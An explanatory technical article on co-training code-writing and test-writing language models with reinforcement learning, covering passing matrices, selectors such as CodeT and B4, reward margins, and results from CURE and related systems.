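# Training code generators and unit-test generators together with reinforcement learning

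## What is trained, and why let a model write the tests?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits language models that write programs, because a computer can score each program by running it on tests, without a human reader. People usually supply those tests, but researchers have recently built systems in which a language model also writes tests and training improves both the tests and the programs.

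The *coder* is the model, or the role of a model, that writes candidate programs, and the *tester* is the one that writes tests for them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles, in a system called CURE. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models that start from the same weights but have opposing goals. In all such training, the reward is meant to show that a program does what was asked. When a model writes the tests, those tests help define what was asked, so the coder can be trained to satisfy mistaken tests.

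### What a unit test contains

A unit test pairs an input for a program with the output that the program should return. For example, if the task is to return the second largest distinct value in a list, the correct output for [5, 5, 3] is 3, since the two fives count once. In Python, this test can be written as `assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3`, which raises an error if the function returns anything else. Code-A1 requires its tester to write tests in this format. Tests for larger software also need a setup, such as a database in a known state.

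A tempting solution sorts the list and takes the second-last item. Sorting [5, 5, 3] gives [3, 5, 5], so this program returns 5. It is a wrong program, and whether anybody finds out depends on the test:

| Test | Program that removes duplicates first | Program that sorts and takes the second-last item |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] should give 3 (a good test) | passes | fails |
| [1, 2, 3] should give 2 (a weak test) | passes | passes |
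| [5, 5, 3] should give 5 (a wrong test) | fails | passes |

A test can be wrong, meaning that it states an incorrect expected output, or weak, meaning that its expected output is correct but wrong programs also pass. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires a useful set of tests to accept a reference solution (a program the researchers take to be correct) and reject plausible but incorrect programs. When a program fails a test, the error may lie in the program, the test, the environment that ran them, or someone's reading of the task, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation*.

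A test consists of an input and an expected output, and the input is easier to produce. Any list of numbers with at least two distinct values works for the task above, and a ten-line script could produce thousands. The expected output is harder because the tester has to work out what a correct program would return without having one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides the right output. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write complete tests from task descriptions, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, 89% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had a bad input. Bad inputs caused at most about a fifth of the faults on each of the seven benchmarks they used.

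Writing a test can still be easier than solving the task, and the case for training testers relies on this. In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a tester can write a correct and demanding test without devising the full algorithm. For example, a person can find the second largest distinct value in [5, 5, 3], which is 3, without writing any code. But this advantage shrinks for the tests that are best at exposing errors. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between choosing inputs that expose errors and predicting the right outputs for them. The correct output for [1, 2, 3] is easy to predict, but that input is nearly useless for finding errors, while [5, 5, 3] is more useful but may lead a careless tester to write 5 as the expected output.

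A tester could avoid the mental arithmetic by writing its own program and running it, but then the expected output is only as reliable as that program. In *DuET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this with GPT-4 Turbo on recent programming-contest problems. When the generated program was wrong on at least one test input, its outputs were right only 39.4% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is a 2024 model, and current models presumably write far fewer wrong programs, but the expected output still depends on the program.

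Taking a majority vote over several predicted outputs improves accuracy but doesn't eliminate errors. In experiments by Han and colleagues, voting raised the accuracy of directly predicted outputs from 65.8% to 74.2% with the same model. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that voted outputs were correct for 87.3% of 150 synthetic tasks audited by humans. Nearly all the errors were empty expected outputs, which a simple filter can remove, so the error rate after filtering should be much lower.

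### Learning from test results

The standard reward for a program $C$ is all or nothing. If the test suite consists of inputs $I_1, \dots, I_m$ with expected outputs $O_1, \dots, O_m$, then

$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I_i) = O_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* assumes an ideal test suite when it states this formula. Real suites are not ideal, and some systems give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

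To turn rewards into learning, both CURE and Code-A1 build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers to the same task, scores them, and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

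$A_i$ is the *advantage* of answer $i$. The update raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, while a clipping rule limits the size of each step. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and Code-A1 samples eight.

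Suppose the coder writes eight programs to find the second-largest distinct number in a list. All eight sort the list and return the second-last item, but only two remove duplicates first. On the good test, [5, 5, 3] with expected output 3, those two pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six return 5 and get 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each correct program an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training on these advantages makes the coder more likely to remove duplicates.

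If the weak test replaces the good one, all eight programs return 2 for [1, 2, 3], so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The coder learns nothing, although six of its eight programs are wrong. The same happens when all eight fail. The result is worse if one of the six wrong programs crashes and the other five run. Those five and the two correct programs then all get an advantage of about +0.38, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the right answer. A wrong test, such as [5, 5, 3] with expected output 5, reverses the signs, giving the wrong programs positive advantages and the correct ones negative advantages.

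Groups with identical scores are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. They found that 28 to 45% of training batches gave no signal for this reason, even though loss curves and accuracy looked normal. GRPO therefore learns only from tasks the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives. A coding task counts as solved when the code passes the tests, so the tests determine which tasks GRPO can learn from.

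### Why the existing tests run short

Ground-truth tests, which come with a task and are treated as correct during training, take human labour to write. Wang and colleagues report in the Code-A1 paper that even carefully curated collections typically have three to five per question. MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python problems, has 3.1 per task. Developers already generate additional tests automatically. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes reusing the tests from two existing collections and running the problems from several others through a synthetic data pipeline to get tests for them.

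Small test suites tend to be weak. The audit behind *CodeAssay* (2026), a code generation benchmark, found incorrect programs that passed the full suite in 59 of 138 tasks. The auditors then repaired tests, task descriptions and reference solutions and graded the same programs again. This changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The 87 had failed before because some of the old tests were impossible for any correct solution to pass. So human-made suites contain wrong tests as well as weak ones. Having many tests doesn't guarantee a useful suite either. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) started from a collection with about 100 generated tests per problem and found many of them too similar to be of much use in training.

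The evidence on how much this harms the coder is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes two experiments that mixed flawed problems into the training data, one with weak tests and one with tests that were wrong or could not be verified. Both flaws did damage, ranging from early stagnation to complete collapse of the training run. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more controlled comparison and found almost no damage. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests as reward and once with a much larger generated set of about 105 tests per task, keeping everything else the same. After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks.

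The original tests did reward bad code. Of 2,821 programs that passed them and failed the larger set, about 48% by weighted count were actually wrong. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so this error does not average out as random noise would. But the untrained model already made these mistakes, and training did not make them more frequent. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short runs, and the collapses in *AceReason-Nemotron* are a reason not to extend it further. Still, the result weakens the argument that more tests must produce a better coder.

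Another argument for generated tests holds despite that result. A fixed suite does not get harder as the coder improves. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, showed on mathematics problems that the share of questions on which every sampled answer is correct keeps growing during training. The model no longer learns from those questions. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling and discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. This preserves the training signal but requires extra sampling, and it cannot make a question useful again once the model always answers it correctly.

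A tester could do so. Once the coder reliably removes duplicates, [5, 5, 3] no longer exposes its mistakes, and the tester might move on to [−4, −1, −3], which defeats programs that start their running maximum at zero. The coder's failures show the tester which mistakes to target, an advantage that Wang and colleagues mention in the CURE paper. Their main reason for training the two together, though, is that the coder's programs can replace the reference solutions that earlier methods used to train testers, which are costly to collect. They also note that a test, once written, can be run on every candidate program, which takes less computation than having a model read and judge each one.

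### The basic loop

Co-training systems differ a great deal in detail, but most of them repeat five steps:

1. The coder reads a task and writes several candidate programs.
2. The tester reads the same task and writes several unit tests. In some systems it also sees the candidate programs.
3. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, executes the programs on the tests and records the results in a *passing matrix*, a table that shows which program passes which test.
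4. A rule converts the matrix into rewards for the programs and for the tests, in some systems by way of a *selector* that first picks out the programs and tests that are probably correct.
5. The learning algorithm compares the rewards within each group, updates the coder and the tester, and starts the next round with the updated models.

CURE uses one model for both roles, so step 5 updates the same weights twice, first on the programs and then on the tests. Code-A1 updates separate weights for each role and rewards its tester for sets of five tests.

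Both systems also use trusted information from outside the training loop. Code-A1 runs every generated test on a reference solution before counting the test. CURE doesn't use reference solutions, but Liang and colleagues note that it still depends on ground-truth tests, which label each program as correct or incorrect. CURE rewards the coder only for passing ground-truth tests and uses the generated tests to train the tester.

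## How does a table of passes and failures become a reward?

When ground-truth tests label every program as correct or wrong, turning a passing matrix into rewards is bookkeeping. Without labels, a system has to work out from the ones and zeros alone which programs and tests are probably correct. Take the second-largest-value task again, and suppose the coder has written five programs. A and B are correct. The other three have unrelated bugs:

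- C sorts the list and takes the second-last item without removing duplicates.
- D tracks the two highest values but starts both at zero, so it fails on negative numbers.
- E remembers only the previous maximum, so it misses a runner-up that comes after the largest value.

The tester has written six tests, and two of them are wrong. In the matrix, 1 means that the program passes.

| | T1: [1, 2, 3] gives 2 | T2: [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | T3: [−4, −1, −3] gives −3 | T4: [7, 2, 9, 4] gives 7 | T5: [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong) | T6: [6, 1, 4] gives 1 (wrong) |
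|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Three selectors on the same matrix

*MaxPass* picks the programs that pass the most tests. Here A, B and C tie at four, because C fails T2 but passes T5. If the tester adds another wrong test like T5, say [8, 8, 6] with expected output 8, C alone has the most passes. MaxPass therefore works only if enough of the tests are correct for a high count to mean a correct program.

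*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also counts how many programs behave alike. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. A and B form a group that scores 2 × 4 = 8, while C is alone and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks A and B, and would still do so after the extra wrong test, by 8 to 5. This method relies on correct programs turning up reasonably often and wrong ones differing from each other. If the coder had written C's bug twice, the two groups would tie at 8.

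*B4* replaces the counting rule with a calculation of probabilities. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, take each group in turn and suppose that its programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the correct tests. They then ask how plausible the whole matrix would be. This depends on four unknown rates: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are correct, and the chances that a wrong program passes a correct test or a wrong one. Since nobody knows these rates, the method averages over their possible values, weighted by prior beliefs. With priors of a convenient form, each average becomes a Beta function, $B(a,b)=\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt$, and the score is a product of four of them:

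$$B(n_1+1,\;k_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\;k_0-n_0+\beta_0)\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\;N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\;M-n_y+1)$$

There are $N$ programs and $M$ tests, and the group contains $n_x$ of the programs and $n_y$ of the tests. The programs outside the group have $k_1$ results on the supposedly correct tests, of which $n_1$ are passes, and $k_0$ results on the supposedly wrong tests, of which $n_0$ are passes. A large $\beta_0$ represents the belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large $\alpha$ favours big groups.

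For A and B, the other three programs pass 8 of 12 runs on T1 to T4 and 1 of 6 on T5 and T6. With $\beta_0=\alpha=10$, the values Chen, Hong and colleagues use in their small example, the score is $B(9,5)\cdot B(2,15)\cdot B(12,4)\cdot B(14,3)\approx 7.1\times10^{-14}$. The runner-up's score is nearly 900 times smaller.

| Group | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 8 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
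| C | 4 | 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| D | 3 | 3 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

B4 assumes that at least one program is correct, that all correct programs pass exactly the same tests, and that a wrong program's result on a test depends only on whether that test is correct. Under these assumptions, Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of tests, the accuracy of MaxPass falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them will eventually pass as many tests as a correct program by luck. They also prove that CodeT benefits from more programs only if correct ones are common enough. In the example, C passes as many tests as A, so with enough samples CodeT would choose wrongly if the coder produced C's bug more often than a correct program.

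To use a selector in training, a system has to convert the selector's choice into rewards. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each selected program 1 and every other program 0. For each test, it draws one of the selected programs at random and gives the test a point if that program passes. A further term rewards tests that catch altered copies of the program by failing them, because otherwise a weak test such as T1 would get the same reward as T2.

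With CodeT or B4 as the selector, A and B get an advantage of +1.22 and the three wrong programs get −0.82. With MaxPass, A, B and C all get +0.82, so training reinforces C's failure to remove duplicates. MaxPass can also reward the wrong test. One time in three, the random draw picks C, and then T5 earns the point instead of T2.

### The reward margin

Counting passes is the simplest of these rules, and it's the one for which Wang and colleagues work out in the CURE paper how good the tests need to be. Compare one correct program with one wrong program on a single generated test. Let $p_u$ be the test accuracy, that is, the share of generated tests that are correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, which leaves four cases:

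| Test | Wrong program | Probability | Lead gained by the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | fails | $p_u(1-p_{01})$ | +1 |
| correct | passes | $p_u\,p_{01}$ | 0 |
| wrong | passes | $(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$ | −1 |
| wrong | fails | $(1-p_u)(1-p_{00})$ | 0 |

The average gain per test is the reward margin:

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The example matrix gives $\mu = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}=\tfrac{1}{6}$. A direct count gives the same result, since the correct programs pass four of the six tests and the wrong ones pass three on average. The margins over the individual wrong programs are 1/3 for E, 1/6 for D and zero for C, so MaxPass cannot separate C from the correct programs.

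If the tester keeps writing independent tests of the same quality, the correct program's lead divided by the number of tests $m$ approaches $\mu$, by the law of large numbers. If $\mu$ is positive, the lead grows without limit and the correct program ends up ahead. If $\mu = 0$, the comparison stays close to a coin toss however many tests there are. If $\mu$ is negative, as it can be when code and tests share a misreading, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

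With $p_u=0.6$, $p_{01}=0.4$ and $p_{00}=0.1$, only the correct program passes a test 36% of the time, and only the wrong one passes 4% of the time, so $\mu=0.36-0.04=0.32$. These values of $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$ are realistic. Chen, Hong and colleagues based the same values on measurements of CodeGen, an older code model, on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues report 36.5% and 9.1% for a model trained with CURE, and 42.2% and 14.7% when they trained the tester with a simpler reward.

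Wang and colleagues also give a guarantee for a finite number of tests. The probability that the correct program has the higher count is at least

$$1-e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

For $\mu=0.32$, this guarantees about 0.19 with 16 tests and about 0.72 with 100. Taken literally, the formula requires more than 230 tests to reach 0.95.

The bound is very loose. The exact probability of success is about 0.98 with 16 tests, and with 100 tests the chance of failure is below one in ten million. Part of the gap comes from how the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded numbers strays from its average. The proof allows each test's result to deviate by up to 2 in either direction, but the results only range from −1 to +1, a total width of 2. Using that width changes the exponent to $-\mu^2m/2$ and raises the guarantees for 16 and 100 tests to 0.56 and 0.994.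 The rest of the gap arises because 60% of tests favour neither program, so the lead fluctuates less than the inequality allows for. The formula does correctly show that halving the margin $\mu$ requires about four times as many tests.

The 0.98 applies to a comparison between two programs. If one correct program is compared with 15 wrong ones, the separate risks of about 1.6% could add up to as much as 24%. More tests reduce that risk and can also make up for a weaker tester. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B was a much worse tester than Llama 3.1 70B when each wrote one test, but comparable when each wrote 100.

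### Why agreement can be evidence

The margin can be positive even when most tests are incorrect. With $p_{01}=0.4$ and $p_{00}=0.1$, it is positive whenever test accuracy exceeds $0.1/0.7$, or about 14%. In the CodeGen data, only about 30% of the tests were correct, and the formula still gives $\mu=0.11$.

So many wrong tests do so little harm because mistakes rarely coincide. To pass a wrong test, a wrong program has to err on that input and also return exactly the value the tester wrongly expected. T6 expects 1 for [6, 1, 4], and none of the five programs returns it, so the test costs all of them equally and changes nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that the two errors match, given that the program errs. If the program errs equally often on the inputs of correct and wrong tests, then $p_{00}=(1-p_{01})\,q$ and

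$$\mu=(1-p_{01})\,\big[\,p_u-(1-p_u)\,q\,\big]$$

In the worked numbers, $q$ is one sixth, but it is much higher for tasks with few possible outputs. When the answer is yes or no, there is only one way to be wrong, so $q=1$ and the margin is positive only if more than half of the tests are correct. Wang and colleagues say that counting passes can fail on such tasks, and also when problem statements are ambiguous or tests are very inaccurate.

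Agreement between programs is informative for the same reason. Suppose there are ten tests, six correct and four wrong, with the same two pass rates. Two wrong programs whose results are independent get the same result with probability 0.52 on each correct test and 0.82 on each wrong one. They match on all ten only about 0.9% of the time, while two correct programs always match. Identical results across a group of programs are therefore strong evidence that the programs are correct, and CodeT and B4 both use this.

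All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once it is known which programs and tests are correct, one result in the matrix gives no information about the others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that programs and tests are independent random samples and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. But in CodeT the same language model writes both the programs and the tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs with similar structure may fail on the same tests, and that a model that misinterprets the problem may write tests that its own wrong programs pass. An agreement reward is only as reliable as the independence assumption, and the matrix has no labels that could show when the assumption fails.

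### How the selectors do on real matrices

Agreement clearly gives some information about which programs are correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 programs per HumanEval task from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. A randomly chosen program was correct 47.0% of the time, while the program CodeT chose was correct 65.8% of the time. On the much harder CodeContests, with 1,000 programs per task, the figures were 0.7% and 2.1%.

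Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the selectors on tasks where some but not all of the sampled programs were correct:

| Programs and tests from | Random choice | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 (range over three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 56.8–58.0% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 70.6–73.1% |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 23.1–25.2% |

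With CodeGen, MaxPass did worse than picking a program at random. If errors were independent and every task had CodeGen's average rates, counting passes over 100 tests should have found a correct program on more than four in five tasks. Either the rates vary so much between tasks that many have no positive margin, or wrong programs and wrong tests agree far more often than chance would predict, and probably both are true.

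These are old models, and the ranking looks different on newer ones. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, had three open-weight models write ten programs and ten test suites per task. Ranking programs by the average share of tests passed, a form of MaxPass, did at least as well as CodeT on quantum-programming tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, scoring 54.1% against CodeT's 51.3%. Choosing a program at random scored 42.0%. They also found it outperformed B4.

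Their explanation is the strict grouping in CodeT and B4, which puts two programs that agree on 99 of 100 tests in different groups, just as if they agreed on none. Menet and colleagues prove that measuring the degree of similarity instead gives an estimate whose signal-to-noise ratio is at least $m^2$ times higher with $m$ test suites, or at least 100 times higher with ten. The number of programs may also matter, since ten samples leave little room for a large group.

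*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives evidence that correct programs do end up in different groups. Cai examined 1,345 stored matrices, each covering 16 programs, from CoSPlay, a system that revises code and tests together while it answers. In 156 of them, at least two programs that passed the stored held-out tests had different results on the generated tests. B4 rules this out for correct programs. The held-out sets had at most eight tests, so some of these programs were presumably wrong.

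Cai mainly asked whether B4 loses accuracy by treating each group as entirely correct or entirely wrong, instead of computing each program's probability exactly. At the usual settings, the exact calculation changed none of 4,035 choices. More precise arithmetic is therefore unlikely to help, and any improvement has to come from better tests or more realistic assumptions.

In 774 of the 1,345 matrices, no program passed all the held-out tests. A selector still picks a program in these cases, and a scheme like ZeroCoder's would then reward a wrong one. Results on selection may therefore not carry over to training, where the rewarded program also influences what the coder writes next.

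Fan and colleagues used all three selectors to produce rewards, and none was consistently best. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average score on code generation rose from 34.7 to 35.1 with MaxPass and to 36.3 with CodeT. B4 reached 39.8 with one value of $\beta_0$ and 36.3 with another. On the two other models, CodeT matched or beat both settings of B4. Changing $\beta_0$ alone moved B4's score by 3.5 points, which is more than most of the gaps between selectors, so these runs don't establish a ranking. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to selector drift, in which a fixed rule can lose accuracy as training changes the programs and tests it sorts.

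## How can a tester learn without reference solutions?

A training system needs a selector only if it has no other way to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. Many coding tasks come with a few ground-truth tests. CURE uses these to label the coder's programs as correct or wrong, then uses the labelled programs to judge the generated tests.

When the tester proposes an input that appears in none of the ground-truth tests, nobody has supplied the right output. Earlier methods ran a reference solution on that input. CURE instead runs the sampled programs that passed all the ground-truth tests, and counts the new test as correct if they all pass it. The coder also keeps producing wrong programs, which should fail a good test.

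Wang and colleagues say that CURE trains "without any ground-truth code as supervision". This means it needs no reference programs, but every training task still needs ground-truth tests. In the main training, the coder's reward comes only from those tests, so the coder can benefit from the tester's training only because the two roles share weights.

### The reward for a test

For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, which gives partial credit, but it is labeled correct only if it passes all of them.

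To score generated test $k$, let $W$ be the number of wrong programs and $w_k$ the number of wrong programs that pass the test. Let $a_k$ be 1 if every correct program passes it, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R_k = a_k W - w_k$$

A test that all the correct programs pass earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. Any other test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. The resulting score is $W$ times an estimate of the reward margin $\mu$ for that single test. Substituting $a_k$ for test accuracy and $w_k/W$ for both of the wrong programs' pass rates reduces the formula for $\mu$ to $a_k - w_k/W$.

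The published formula needs a small correction to give this result. Write $B_{l,k}=1$ if program $l$ passes test $k$, and $I_l=1$ if program $l$ is correct. The paper defines $a_k$ as the product of $I_l B_{l,k}$ over all 16 programs, so a single wrong program makes it zero. If there are no wrong programs, then $W$ is zero instead. Either way the positive term vanishes, and no test could score higher than one that every program fails. The product should run over the correct programs only:

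$$a_k = \prod_{l:\,I_l=1} B_{l,k}$$

The corrected version is evidently the intended one, because it matches the paper's explanation in words. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a follow-up system, describes the same rule.

The table applies the corrected rule to the five programs and six tests from the second-largest-value example. Programs A and B are correct, and C, D and E are wrong. The last two columns show what happens if the coder writes only C, D and E.

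| Test | Wrong programs that pass | Reward | Advantage | Reward without A and B | Advantage without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (weak) | 3 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| T2 | 1 | 2 | +1.34 | 2 | +0.45 |
| T3 | 1 | 2 | +1.34 | 2 | +0.45 |
| T4 (weak) | 3 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| T5 (wrong) | 1 | −1 | −1.34 | 2 | +0.45 |
| T6 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 3 | +1.34 |

With all five programs, the rule works well. T2 and T3 each expose two of the three bugs and become more likely. The weak tests and T6, which no program passes, score zero. That is below the average reward of 0.5, so they become less likely. T5 scores lowest because C passes it and the correct programs fail it.

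Weak ground-truth tests can reverse this result. Suppose the task came with only T1 and T3 as ground-truth tests. C passes both, so it counts as correct. T2, which exposes C's failure to remove duplicates, now fails a program labelled correct and scores −1, the lowest reward of the six. One mislabelled program is enough, because a test has to pass every program labelled correct. Such mislabelling is probably not rare, given how often the *CodeAssay* audit found wrong programs that passed a full test suite.

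### Tasks on which every program is wrong

If the coder writes only C, D and E, none of the programs is correct. All six tests then count as correct, because there is no correct program that could fail them. Each test's reward becomes the number of programs that fail it. T6 gets the highest reward because its expected output is wrong and matches no program's output, while the correct tests T1 and T4 get the lowest.

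Setting $a_k$ to 0 in such cases would not help. It would lower every test's reward by the same amount, $W$, so subtracting the group average would leave the advantages unchanged. To avoid the problem, the training code has to leave that task's tests out of the update.

On average, the rule would give higher scores to wrong tests than to correct ones on these tasks. Assume again that a wrong program passes a correct test 40% of the time and a wrong test 10% of the time. With 16 wrong programs, a correct test earns 9.6 points on average and a wrong test 14.4.

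Neither the explanation in the CURE paper nor the derivation in its appendix covers tasks without a correct program, so how they are handled depends on the reward-assignment module in the training code that Wang and colleagues released. Such tasks are probably common. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 25.6% of the CodeContests evaluation tasks per attempt, and failures tend to concentrate on the hardest tasks. But the accuracy of its unit tests on the same evaluation tasks rose from 43.8% to 86.0% during training. Either the code skips tasks without a correct program, or the other tasks provide enough good signal to outweigh them.

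*RLAnything* reduces the number of tasks with no correct program by rewriting hard tasks. When fewer than 20% of the coder's programs are correct, a language model writes an easier version of the task, together with new tests. The system keeps the new version if the coder's success rate rises but stays below 80%. It also makes very easy tasks harder. Wang and colleagues found that these changes made generated tests better at distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 48.5% on the LiveBench benchmark and by 6 to 8 points on two others. The experiment changed both hard and easy tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having no correct program. Rewriting tasks also adds a source of error, because a model now writes some of the tests that the system treats as ground truth.

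### What 350 training steps changed

Wang and colleagues trained CURE on 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, open-weight models from Alibaba with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and trained each for 350 steps. They call the resulting models ReasonFlux-Coder-7B and ReasonFlux-Coder-14B.

The tester receives the task description but not the candidate programs. Its instructions are to write one accurate test that can tell correct code from incorrect code. The prompt also includes advice to choose an input the model can handle reliably, work out the output step by step, and change the input if it is unsure.

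Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of a single program by 5.3. The third measure combines the two skills. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and MaxPass chooses among the programs. This best-of-16 accuracy rose by 9.0 points. The results for the 14B model, in per cent before and after training, were:

| Benchmark | Test accuracy | One program | Best of 16 |
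|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

Training improved test accuracy much more than it improved selection. The 14B model's test accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, but choosing among 16 programs with its own tests added 11.7 points over a single program after training, compared with 9.4 before, averaged across the benchmarks. For the 7B model, the benefit of selection grew more, from 6.3 to 11.3 points. Inaccurate tests can already select fairly well, as the formula for the reward margin implies, and no test can help when all 16 programs are wrong.

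Two tests that Wang and colleagues print from the trained 14B model also show how a correct test can be weak. The task is to split a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of their first elements is as small as possible. For [2, 3, 4, 1], the model finds the right answer, 6, by listing the three possible splits, without needing a general algorithm. For [4, 1, 5, 2, 6], it correctly gets 7. But a program that adds the three smallest numbers passes both tests, even though it is wrong because the sum must always include the list's first element. For [9, 1, 2, 3], it returns 6 instead of 12.

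Wang and colleagues measured test accuracy against programs they treated as correct. CodeContests and MBPP include such programs, but for the other benchmarks they used programs that were written by another language model, QwQ-32B, and passed all the ground-truth tests. Some of these programs may still be wrong, because weak tests can miss errors. Part of the 7B model's gain could also come from learning the required format, since 9% of its tests were unreadable before training, compared with only 1% for the 14B model.

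The standard errors for single-program accuracy are below half a point, so sampling noise doesn't explain those gains. But these standard errors come from 16 repeated evaluations and don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The best-of-16 figures come from one evaluation per benchmark.

CodeContests includes reference solutions, but CURE didn't use them in training. Wang and colleagues could have trained a second tester with these solutions for comparison, but their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't include one. The results show that a tester can improve a great deal without reference solutions, but not how much more accurate it would be with them.

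### Which parts of the method mattered

One ablation replaced CURE's test reward with a simpler one that gives 1 if all the correct programs pass the test and 0 otherwise. With this rule, the tester can earn full reward for trivial tests. After 100 steps with the 14B model, wrong programs passed both correct and wrong tests about 6 percentage points more often than with CURE's reward.

If test accuracy were 70% in both cases, the reward margin would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's. With the larger margin, equally reliable selection would need about a quarter fewer tests. This is a useful improvement, but wrong programs still passed more than a third of the correct tests. CURE's reward counts how many sampled programs fail a test, so the tester gets no credit for catching a bug that none of those programs contain.

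Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model only on samples with positive rewards, without reinforcement learning. This did worse than CURE, and they attribute the gap to the loss of negative examples. In another run, they trained the model only on writing code. It did not learn to write accurate tests, even though the same model does both jobs, and its best-of-16 results were worse.

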